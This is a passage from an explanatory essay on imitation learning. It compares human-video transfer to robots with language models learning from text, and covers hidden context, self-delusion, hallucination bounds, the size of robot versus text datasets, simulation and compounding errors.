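Kareer and colleagues tested that more directly in Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025). People did household tasks for three to five hours each while wearing a camera on the head and small ones on the wrists. Software estimated the positions of 17 points on each hand in every frame and reduced them to a single moving position and orientation, which is also how the team describes the path of a robot's gripper. The researchers did not estimate how far the hand was open, because this is difficult while it is holding something, so the robot had to learn when to grip from robot data alone.

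The researchers started with π0.5, a robot foundation model (a large network trained on many robot tasks), and trained it further on an equal mixture of the human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. Each test included something that appeared only in the human recordings.

| Task | What only the people had shown | Score with robot data alone | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|---|
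| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

Without the human recordings, the robot put the eggs in either carton roughly at random. It could already pick up an egg and put it down, and the recordings showed it which egg should go where. Performance on a fifth task, sorting tools into a box and latching the lid, rose by 59 percentage points. Here too, the robot data already contained the separate movements, but only the human recordings combined them in that way.

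The benefit depended on how varied the model's earlier robot training had been. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with versions trained on less varied robot data. Adding human recordings did not help versions trained on no robot data or on a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. It helped considerably at three quarters or more, and most when the training also included many other types of robot. In the versions with little robot training, human and robot recordings produced separate patterns of activity inside the network, and these patterns overlapped more as the variety increased. This suggests that a network trained to control many different bodies learns to represent a task in a way that doesn't depend much on any one of them.

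On the table-clearing task, the team also tried replacing the human recordings with recordings from a different model of robot arm. These helped too, but the robot did less well with either kind than with its own recordings. On the egg and dresser tasks, human recordings were nearly as good as the robot's own. By this measure, human recordings are comparable to those from another unfamiliar robot, and they are not an especially poor source.

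This study is only limited evidence about ordinary film. The participants repeated set tasks while keeping their hands in view, much as a teleoperator would, and the study used only some tens of hours of these recordings. The mismatch also shrank because there was more robot data, most of it from teleoperation. Someone with little robot data can't make up for it with film of people, at least not by this method.

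Transfer between robots has gone further. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's next model folded laundry with a robot for which it had no folding data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the robot was a pair of UR5e industrial arms, and it succeeded with 80% of T-shirts. The folding data came from other robot arms, so the recordings included real commands and the model only had to adapt to a different body.

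With a humanoid robot, the correspondence problem extends to the whole body, because the person in the film walks and bends as well as reaches. For *λ0*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 500 hours of people wearing a headset and body trackers while doing 827 kinds of everyday task in homes, shops and offices. They mounted the camera at the same height as the robot's camera and edited the film to replace the people's forearms with those of the robot, a Unitree G1.

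To convert the movements, the researchers first shrank a model of the person's body to the robot's height and adjusted its posture until the hands reached their original positions. Next they corrected the result for the robot's own proportions. Then they ran the movement through the robot's controller, measured where the hands actually went and adjusted the controller's inputs over several rounds. In a trial on 50 tasks, the last two steps reduced the average error in hand position from 17 cm, which would make the robot miss a cup, to 3.8 cm, which is still nearly the width of an egg.

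After this conversion, the robot could learn some tasks without any robot demonstrations of them. For closing a laptop and pulling a curtain, 200 human demonstrations gave an average score of 53%, compared with 60% for 50 demonstrations by teleoperation. Each human demonstration took 33 seconds of labour and each teleoperated one took 141 seconds, because teleoperation needed two people. The human set took 111 minutes in total and the teleoperated set 117, so an hour of labour produced roughly the same result either way. The advantage of human demonstrations is that people can record them without a robot, so many people can do it at once and in places where a robot would be impractical.

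Human recordings helped more as preparation for robot training than as a replacement for it. Xu and colleagues kept the robot demonstrations fixed and varied how much of the 500 hours of human recordings the model trained on beforehand. Its average progress on four tasks rose steadily from 60% with none of the recordings to 80% with all of them, and the last two doublings of recording time added about four points each.

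The model had also trained on public first-person films of hands handling objects, some with hand positions estimated by software. When the team left those films out of the training, the robot completed 20 of 40 trials instead of 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the 500 hours of whole-body recordings, it completed only 9. Those recordings clearly helped, and people had made them for the purpose, with trackers on their bodies and a camera at the robot's height.

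## What does text leave out about the person who wrote it?

The λ0 researchers recorded people from roughly the robot's point of view. Nobody does this for writers. A journalist works from interview notes and memories of the room, calls someone to check a date, and may spend a week revising. A language model in training gets only the article. It has to output the same symbols as the journalist with less information and in far less time.

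### Copying someone who knows more

Let *s* be the text so far and *c* the hidden context, meaning everything else that affected the writer's choice of the next token. The writer follows a policy π(*a* | *s*, *c*). The model never sees *c*, so under log loss it does best by averaging over the contexts that could lie behind the text:

π(*a* | *s*) = Σ P(*c* | *s*) π(*a* | *s*, *c*), summed over every possible *c*

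*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proved this for imitation in general. It calls the difference between the two policies the imitation gap.

The average can be a bad policy even if every demonstrator acts perfectly. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first needs a code and gives 1 point. Of the other three, one picked at random each time gives 2 points, and each of the other two takes away 2 points. The demonstrator knows which door gives 2 points and opens it. An imitator without that knowledge learns to open one of the three unlocked doors at random, and loses two-thirds of a point on average. It would do better to work out the code by trial and error, but no demonstration shows this.

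*RAIL* (2026) reports that the problem remains even when the same teacher comments on the student's own attempts, because the advice still depends on information the student lacks.

### When a guess becomes evidence

Suppose a model is continuing a short biography of an obscure chemist, Ada Moss, and has reached "Date of birth:". It has learned enough to narrow the date to three equally likely days. Nine in ten biographers look the date up, and the tenth can't find it.

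| What the writer knew (hidden context) | Probability | What the writer puts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 30% | 4 March |
| 9 June | 30% | 9 June |
| 2 October | 30% | 2 October |
| Nothing | 10% | Unknown |

A perfectly trained model gives the four continuations these same probabilities, so it states a date 90% of the time. Two of the three dates are wrong, so the model states a false date 60% of the time, although none of the biographers ever stated one.

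Say the model samples "9 June". The date is now part of the text from which it predicts the next token. Among biographers, only those who knew that the date was 9 June wrote it, so the probability of that context rises from 30% to 100%:

P(*c* = 9 June | *s*, "9 June") = (0.3 × 1) / 0.3 = 1

The model picked 9 June at random, and the chance that the date is right is still one in three. But if the next sentence mentions Moss's age, the model will calculate it from that date without hedging, which would be reasonable if a biographer had written the date.

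Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In their simplest case, one box contains a prize and another a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A model trained on the expert's choices opens a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. The correct probability is 50%. To get it, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, written do(*a*), which carries no information about the hidden context:

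P(*c* | do(*a*)) = P(*c*)

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, training a model on an expert who usually picked the best one. In two of three twenty-round runs, the model settled on a wrong machine when it counted its own choices as evidence of which machine was best. It found the best machine every time when it treated those choices as interventions instead.

Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network removes the bias, because the model already predicts its training data correctly. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that guesses that a paper's author is "Maxwell" and then builds on that guess. They proved that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results eliminates the bias in a simplified setting, and they used this method to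 reduce it in small models playing simple games. Retraining helps because the data then include the model's own guesses, so the guesses in the data are no longer reliably right.

A model that could recognise its own text might learn to give less weight to the guesses in it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B read answers to 20 prompts, some written by itself and some by four other models, and measured its uncertainty by how widely its next-token probabilities were spread. The pretrained version was about equally uncertain whoever had written the answer. After further training, the model was markedly more certain when reading its own answers. A purely pretrained model therefore seems to treat its own words like anyone else's, as the self-delusion argument assumes. Further training changes this, but the experiments did not test whether the model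 also gives its own guesses less weight.

Sometimes there is no hidden context behind the model's words. A person who writes "I've thought of a number" normally has one in mind, but a model can copy the sentence without having chosen one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that if the model names a number when asked later, that is no evidence that it had picked one earlier. The model computes its answer from the text so far, which now includes the question.

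### Invented facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Errors like these would occur even if the training text contained no false statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't read. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already put a number on the problem. Their result applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For facts without a pattern, it says roughly that

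rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts seen exactly once in training − small corrections

If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts seen once can be used to estimate how many the model has not seen at all. Similarly, if a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next bird will be a new species.

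Log loss pushes a model towards calibration, so the objective that makes it a good imitator also leads it to invent facts. A model could avoid this by answering "I don't know" to almost everything, but it would then predict text badly.

Experiments broadly agree with the theory. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, changing the share of novel facts in the training data changed the rate of invention as predicted. *PhantomBench* (2026) finds that models respond to concepts that do not exist much as they do to rare real ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) proposes a different cause of hallucination, that a model misinterprets a prompt and falls back on a pattern common in pretraining. A model could fail in this way even if it had all the relevant facts.

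Self-delusion explains why the model builds on the first wrong date instead of treating it as a possible error, but not why it wrote that date. Kalai and colleagues stress that their result holds for any model fitted to the distribution of text, even one that doesn't write word by word.

Text is a poor source for learning to admit ignorance, because people who don't know a chemist's birthday rarely publish a page saying so. Further training could teach a model to do it, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only raise the score. They suggest telling the model in advance that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points at *t* = 0.9. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model's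 chance of being right is above *t*.

### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the same mismatch as a reason for more optimism about what models can learn. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply the primes, while a model predicting the page has to factor the product, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists can write up results they have already seen, but the model has to predict them. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. Yudkowsky also concluded that predicting text is harder than being a human, and that models trained to do it would probably not think the way people do.

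Reviewers on the forum LessWrong mostly accepted that training on human text does not limit a model to human ability. One objected that being human has no such limit either, because more intelligent people do better at it too, and that the post's title overstates its argument. A network trained to predict is not necessarily a predictor in any deeper sense. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that people predict sensations at the same level at which models predict tokens.

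We can also infer little about how well a particular model will do from how hard it is to predict text perfectly. A model that can't factor large numbers will spread its probability over plausible primes, as in the averaging formula. It will have a high loss on those few tokens and improve elsewhere. Training rewards a model for working out the hidden context, but only as far as the text contains clues and the network can use them. A better understanding of chemistry might help the model predict the results of Moss's experiments, but however intelligent it was, it couldn't work out her birthday if nothing in the text or the training data bears on it.

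### The missing drafts

Writers also leave out most of the thinking behind what they write. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a physics professor who thinks silently about a student's question before answering. The transcript contains only the answer, so a model predicting it must somehow make up for the missing thinking.

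A page is only a rough record of the writer's actions. The writer also deleted sentences, moved paragraphs and perhaps wrote the opening last. A mathematician may fill a notebook with failed attempts before publishing two pages. A model that copies those pages token by token follows a different order from the one in which the mathematician worked.

The missing steps can be as simple as counting the letters in a word, which people seldom do in writing. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered one.

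Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to restore the reasoning that text leaves out. They divided 480 million tokens of mathematical web text into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the background knowledge and steps that might have led the author to it. The researchers then continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the text and the reconstructed thoughts together. They compared this with training on other data, using up to 8 billion tokens in each case, and tested the models on competition problems from MATH and school word problems from GSM8K.

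| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of text without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the original text with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original text with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The reconstructed thoughts helped more than nearly 17 times as much human writing. Some of the gain probably came from GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model than TinyLlama. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, which helped less. When the team separated the thoughts from their passages and mixed them with unrelated text, the scores fell to 22.4% and 20.2%. Models apparently learn more when thoughts appear with the words they led to.

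TinyLlama could also learn to write the thoughts itself. Ruan and colleagues gave it GPT-4o-mini's thoughts for 240 million tokens, then had it write four candidates for each passage of another 1.9 billion. They picked among the candidates at random, using these weights:

weight = *p*(thought, text) / *q*(thought | text)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the thought followed by the text, and *q* is the probability of writing that thought after seeing the text. Thoughts get more weight if they are plausible in themselves and make the text easier to predict. A model trained on the chosen thoughts then wrote the next set. MATH scores rose for three rounds and ended well above those of models trained on the raw text for the same number of tokens.

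These were small experiments on mathematics, where the steps behind a claim are unusually easy to reconstruct. The reconstructed thoughts could plausibly have led to the text, but the author may have reasoned differently.

### Writing for people who aren't there

Other records of behaviour usually leave out even more. Film from a car's dashboard doesn't show where the driver means to go, and film of someone cooking doesn't show why she turned down the heat. Her speech can leave things out too, because a friend in the kitchen can see what she means by "pass me that". Someone writing a recipe has to name the pan, give the temperature and explain how to tell when the onions are done, because the readers are somewhere else.

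This reduces both averaging and self-delusion. If the text so far makes the hidden context clear, P(*c* | *s*) is close to 1 for a single context, and the average is nearly the same as that writer's policy. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to matter little where observations are informative enough. If Moss's biography had opened with her date of birth, the model could have copied it. In a simulated navigation task, Weihs and colleagues found that a student learned best from teachers who could see about as much as it could. People who write for strangers know more than their readers, but they try to write pages that make sense without that extra knowledge.

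Texts vary widely in how much context they leave out. "Same place at seven?" means little to anyone but the two friends making the plan, while readers need almost no outside context to understand an encyclopedia article. The user of a language model can also supply missing context, for instance by pasting in the notes for a report.

Ruan and colleagues suspect that the process behind film and other non-text data is even harder to see than the process behind writing. Writers often describe their own process. In chess, for example, a plain game record lists only the moves, but an annotated one also explains what each player feared, and a language model can train on both.

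## How much more data is there for text than for robots?

Annotated chess games are a tiny part of the writing that a language model can train on. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) learned from about 300 billion tokens, as Potter recounts, and the largest models now train on tens of trillions. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of text good enough for training, allowing for some repeated use. Epoch AI, which released the estimate, gave a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

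Robots have far less training data than language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the two in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings he knew of lasted about one year. If robots need as much data as chatbots and people keep collecting it at the same rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away.

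The figure for text is easy to check. A token is about 0.75 words, and a person reads about 250 words a minute, so for 15 trillion tokens

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes ≈ 86,000 years

By the same calculation, GPT-3's training text would take 1,700 years to read, and the whole stock of 300 trillion tokens 1.7 million years.

### The collections since 2025

The figure for robots went out of date within three months. The robotics company Generalist announced 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025, in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, and had more than half a million by April 2026. 虎嗅网's *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026) reports that the Chinese data company Mifeng had passed a million hours by late August. NVIDIA has a collection of the same size, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026).

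| Date | Collection | Hours | Length in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Largest teleoperated set known to Goldberg | about 9,000 | 1 |
| November 2025 | Generalist | 270,000 | 31 |
| April 2026 | Generalist | over 500,000 | 57 |
| August 2026 | Mifeng | over 1 million | 114 |
| November 2026 | NVIDIA | 1 million | 114 |

There is still about 750 times as much text as there is data in the largest of these, but only 15 times as much if we count just GPT-3's training text. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of data within two years, using up to 600,000 people. That would be 1,140 years of data, or two-thirds as much as GPT-3's training text.

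Goldberg would not count most of these hours, because he was asking for video combined with a robot's motor commands, and the new collections mostly record people. Generalist trains the base version of its GEN-1 model on data from devices that people wear, with no robot data, and NVIDIA's recordings combine first-person video with tracked head and hand movements. The phone and robot maker Xiaomi (2026) reports 100,000 hours from handheld grippers for its own model and just over 7,200 hours, or less than a year, from its robots.

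The recordings are also harder to get than web pages. NVIDIA has released only a tenth of its collection. Lightwheel, another data company, has published 100,000 hours of first-person video (Paxton, 2026, *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*).

### Is an hour of reading worth an hour of movement?

Comparing hours is convenient but fairly arbitrary. Someone reading at 250 words a minute takes in 20,000 tokens an hour. A robot that receives a command every 20 milliseconds, as π0 is meant to, carries out 180,000 commands an hour, and each one sets several joints. At that rate, the 500,000-hour collection contains 90 billion commands. If we count tokens and commands instead of hours, there is about 170 times as much text as robot data in that collection, rather than 1,500 times as much.

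Measured in bytes, there is more robot data than text. Fifteen trillion tokens take up roughly 60 terabytes, while Generalist was handling dozens of petabytes in 2025, which is hundreds of times more. Most of that robot data is repetitive, since one frame of video looks much like the next and an arm may need fifty commands to cross a table. A written instruction such as "Whisk the egg whites until stiff" describes several minutes of work in a few tokens, although it leaves out the wrist's movements.

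Goldberg's comparison also measures robot data by how long the demonstrators worked but text by how long it would take to read, and writing is much slower than reading. If writers finish 1,000 words an hour, 15 trillion tokens took about 1.3 million years to write.

None of these units measures how many different situations the data cover. In four years, Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of recordings from robots that sorted more than 100 million packages, or about seven seconds per package. That is far more than the one-year dataset in his comparison, but a robot can't learn to cook from recordings of package sorting.

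### Why text piled up and movement didn't

When someone writes a repair manual, the manual itself is a complete record of the words they wrote. People published such writing for their own reasons, such as selling something, winning an argument or helping a stranger fix a boiler, and companies that train language models later collected it. Washing the dishes leaves no record of the person's movements unless someone records them separately.

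Movement is recorded only when someone sets out to record it. 虎嗅网 describes a seamstress whose factory gave its workers head-mounted cameras and paid them an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear them. She sews just as she did before, but somebody has to buy the cameras, pay the workers and process the video. She also repeats the same few movements all day: spreading cloth, folding it and stitching. Other companies pay people to film themselves at home. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on Memories.ai, a start-up that buys film of physical work from gig workers and says that three leading AI companies are among its customers.

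*具身数采隐性账本高昂* (喻, 2026) gives prices from the Chinese industry. An hour of teleoperation data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan, and an hour from portable devices costs 100 to 200. An hour of first-person video can cost as little as 40 to 50 yuan to produce, plus about as much again to cut, label and store. But an unnamed expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* put processing at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 for filming.

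Reading 15 trillion tokens would take 750 million hours. At these prices, collecting that many hours of data by teleoperation would cost 375 to 750 billion yuan, or roughly $50 to $110 billion at seven yuan to the dollar. First-person video would cost 60 to 75 billion yuan by the lower estimate and 450 to 600 billion by the higher one. Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told 喻 that a company may spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing to train on an hour of useful data as it spent to obtain it, and that it finds out whether the data were any good only after that spending.

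Goldberg proposes making robot data accumulate more as text did, as a by-product of work people already pay for. Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi's sorting machines record data while earning money. To make such robots reliable enough to sell, he would combine learning with conventional engineering, in which people write out the geometry and physics step by step. The robots could then move on to similar tasks, as Ambi's did from sorting packages to stacking them. Existing factory robots are less useful because most repeat the same weld or coat of paint, and their owners save little of the data. General-purpose robots would produce varied recordings, but nobody has built them yet.

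### More hours or more kinds of situation?

Robot models do improve steadily with more data. Generalist took models that it had pretrained on different amounts of data, trained them further on 16 sets of tasks and measured their error in predicting the next action. The error followed a power law:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α

Here *D* is the number of recordings used in pretraining, and *D*c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is four times as much if α is 0.5 and about a thousand times as much if α is 0.1. In blind comparisons on real robots, models with more pretraining also completed more tasks. The largest models benefited most. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 7 billion kept improving.

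Generalist also compared eight pretraining sets from different suppliers and concluded that quality and variety matter more than volume, although the best and worst sets differed by only about 5% in prediction error. A 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, summarised in *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), offers stronger support. It found that a robot's success with unfamiliar objects and places followed a power law in the number of different objects and places in its training. Adding settings helped far more than adding demonstrations in the same setting.

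The market for robot data discourages variety. Li told 喻 that once a collection team has found a location, it wants to record as many saleable hours there as it can, while the people training the model want new tasks and new rooms. Web text didn't have this problem because its writers weren't being paid by the hour to produce training data.

Poor demonstrations can make a model worse. In a package-grasping project at Ant Group's robotics company, some operators moved slowly and hesitantly, and the model learned to hesitate too, stopping halfway through a reach. The team fixed this by having its fastest operator record several hundred new demonstrations.

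### The price of precision

Variety helps a robot cope with a new kitchen, but many jobs also require accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured how much data accuracy takes. They used behaviour cloning to train a simulated arm to push a square peg into a square hole, with clearances ranging from 10 mm down to 4 mm. More demonstrations always reduced failures, but by much less when the fit was tight. Halving the failure rate required multiplying the number of demonstrations by 2.6 at 10 mm and by 38 at 4 mm.

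They found that the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, *N*, fitted the formula

log₂ *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *P* is the clearance and *m* and *n* are fitted constants. The constant *c* is a limit that the system can approach but never reach, however much data it has. For the peg it was 2.35 mm. As *P* gets close to *c*, the fraction grows without bound, and *N* grows exponentially with the fraction. Putting the published constants into the formula gives these approximate numbers of demonstrations:

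| Clearance | For 50% success | For 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations, since typical training sets in the study had between 200 and 2,000 demonstrations. All the results come from simulation, and each policy learned its task without the broad pretraining that a robot foundation model gets. Such pretraining can greatly reduce how many demonstrations a task needs. In some tests, Generalist's GEN-1 needed a tenth as much task-specific data as its predecessor.

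Xu and colleagues also found ways to gain precision that take less effort than collecting more data. A camera on the robot's wrist lowered the limit from 3.85 mm to 2.35 mm. Changing the demonstrations lowered it further, to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrations came from a program that made two small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. A version that went straight in succeeded only about half the time, but the policy learned better from its successes. The original program's corrections were hard to learn from because the camera could show nearly the same view before two different movements.

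### Can a simulator supply the demonstrations?

A computer can generate demonstrations far faster than people can record them. NVIDIA produced 750,000 in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human work. Adding them to real data improved the performance of its GR00T N1 robot model by 40% compared with using real data alone.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) uses no real robot data. Its simulator has more than 200,000 indoor scenes and varies the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions. A program that plans grasps and movements carried out the tasks, sometimes failing and trying again, and produced 1.7 million demonstrations. The trained model then controlled a real arm in four real settings with unfamiliar objects. In 120 pick-and-place trials, it succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for a version of π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real recordings.

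*MolmoB0T* attributes its advantage to the simulated data, but the network mattered too. When the researchers trained a copy of the older π0 network on their simulated demonstrations, it succeeded 46.5% of the time. That was much better than π0 with its original training, but only slightly better than π0.5. Most of the lead over π0.5 therefore depended on using a different network with the same data.

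Still, the result counts against Goldberg's view that simulation is unreliable for handling objects. He accepts that it works for robots that fly or walk, but argues that an error of less than a millimetre in a grasp can make a robot drop a glass of water. But picking up an object and putting it down tolerates small errors better than most manual work does. In *MolmoB0T*'s harder test, a mobile robot had to pull open real doors. It grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults caused some of the problems.

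Simulation also adds some kinds of variety much more easily than others. The software can furnish another thousand rooms automatically, but *MolmoB0T*'s demonstrations cover only six kinds of task, such as picking up an object or opening a door. Each kind needed a program that could already do the task in the simulator.

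## Do a language model's mistakes build up, and what do they cost?

More data makes a mistake at any one step less likely but never rules it out. A language model writing a 1,000-token answer has 1,000 chances to go wrong, and after the first wrong token it is continuing a text that no person wrote. This is much like a robot's position after a poor grasp. Both have left the situations that their demonstrators recorded, so their next action may well be wrong too.

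### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose a policy trained by behaviour cloning picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations its demonstrator recorded, and a run lasts *H* steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of mistakes would be ε*H*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much worse it can get when a mistake leads to others. At worst, the learner never finds its way back. A mistake at the first step then spoils all *H* steps, a mistake at the second spoils *H* − 1, and so on. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, so

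expected wrong steps ≤ ε(*H* + (*H* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ε*H*²/2

Their bound is ε*H*², so a run twice as long can lose four times as much. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives it as the smaller of *H* and ε*H*², since a run of *H* steps can have at most *H* wrong ones. With ε = 0.001, the numbers are as follows.

| Steps in the run | Expected wrong steps if mistakes stay separate | If the learner never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's bound |
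|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 10,000 |

A car trained to copy a careful driver can make mistakes that build up. The recordings it learns from contain only views from the middle of the lane. If the car drifts towards the verge, the view is unlike any in the recordings, so it steers badly and drifts further.

Mistakes can also build up in a plain sequence of symbols. If a learner continues an alternating pattern by looking at the last symbol, one mistake puts every later symbol out of step until a second mistake corrects the pattern. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a formula by Kääriäinen that fits this case. When the chance of a mistake at each step is ε = 0.001, the learner gets about 284 of 1,000 symbols wrong.

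### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first copies recorded demonstrations. Then it tries the task itself, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. If the task is driving, the training data now include views from the edge of the road, labelled with the instruction to steer back. The learner retrains on everything collected so far and tries again. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

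How much DAgger helps depends on recoverability, which is how little a wrong action costs if the demonstrator's behaviour resumes afterwards. Foster and colleagues give a formal definition. Let *Q*ₕ(*x*, *a*) be the expected reward from step *h* onwards if the learner takes action *a* in state *x* and the demonstrator makes every later choice. Writing π★ for the demonstrator's policy,

μ = the largest value of *Q*ₕ(*x*, π★(*x*)) − *Q*ₕ(*x*, *a*) over all states, actions and steps

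μ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss, so a small μ means high recoverability. DAgger's expected loss over *H* steps is roughly με*H*, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner gets into. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the expected loss is about 1 if μ is 1. If one action can ruin the whole run, μ is 1,000 and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

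Most wrong words are recoverable. If a good writer took over an essay after a clumsy adjective, the essay could still turn out well. However, μ, the formal measure of recoverability, depends on the single worst action, and some wrong words are very harmful, such as the wrong dose on a prescription. By this measure, text as a whole is not especially recoverable, although disastrous tokens are probably rare.

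A low μ also doesn't mean the learner knows how to recover. Writers delete most of their mistakes before anyone else sees them, which keeps most examples of recovery out of the training text. Transcripts and forum threads preserve some corrections, but no one can ask the people who wrote the training text what they would have written after a language model's mistake.

### Does copying longer behaviour take more demonstrations?

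Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that behaviour cloning needs less help than the older bound suggests. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner minimises log loss on *n* recorded runs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ 8*R* ln(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

Here *R* is the largest total reward for a run and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. The horizon *H* does not appear. With a reward of at most 1, a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to keep the loss below 0.1, whether each run has 100 steps or 10,000. A real network can represent far more than a million policies, so the example shows only that the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the length of the run.

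The proof measures error over whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever one we follow. The recorded runs are therefore enough to put an upper limit on that chance. A disagreement can lower a run's total reward by at most *R*. The older analysis put a limit on the average error per step and multiplied it by the number of steps, which didn't account for longer recordings also containing more actions to learn from.

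The result depends on three conditions. First, the total reward must not grow with the length of the run, as when a whole proof gets a single grade. If every step earns a reward, the loss can grow in proportion to *H*, which is still better than *H*². Second, the same network must choose the action at every step, as a language model does, so that what it learns from one part of a run helps with the rest. Third, the network must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly.

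Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, in runs of 50 to 500 steps. Longer runs did not make the imitators noticeably worse. But when a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, the loss did grow with length. The researchers attribute this to the task itself, because longer strings required a more complex policy.

This result isn't limited to text, since one of the tests involved walking. But the demonstrator in that test was a neural network with the same design as the imitator, acting on the same information. A person steering a robot differs from the imitator in both ways. A learner can also never match continuous movements exactly, and in some systems the small errors can grow exponentially.

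Writers don't meet the conditions either. The same writer might continue the same sentence in several ways, and for demonstrators who act randomly, the bound becomes roughly

expected loss ≲ √(σ² ln(|Π|/δ) / *n*) + *R* ln(*n*) ln(|Π|/δ) / *n*

With many demonstrations, the square-root term dominates, so halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward. It is never more than *R*², so the horizon still doesn't appear. A writer who picks at random between "big" and "large" adds almost nothing to σ², whereas a mathematician who picks at random between a sound approach and a dead end adds a lot. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as *H*² again, even if the learner can question the demonstrator, but it grows only as *H* if no single choice matters much.

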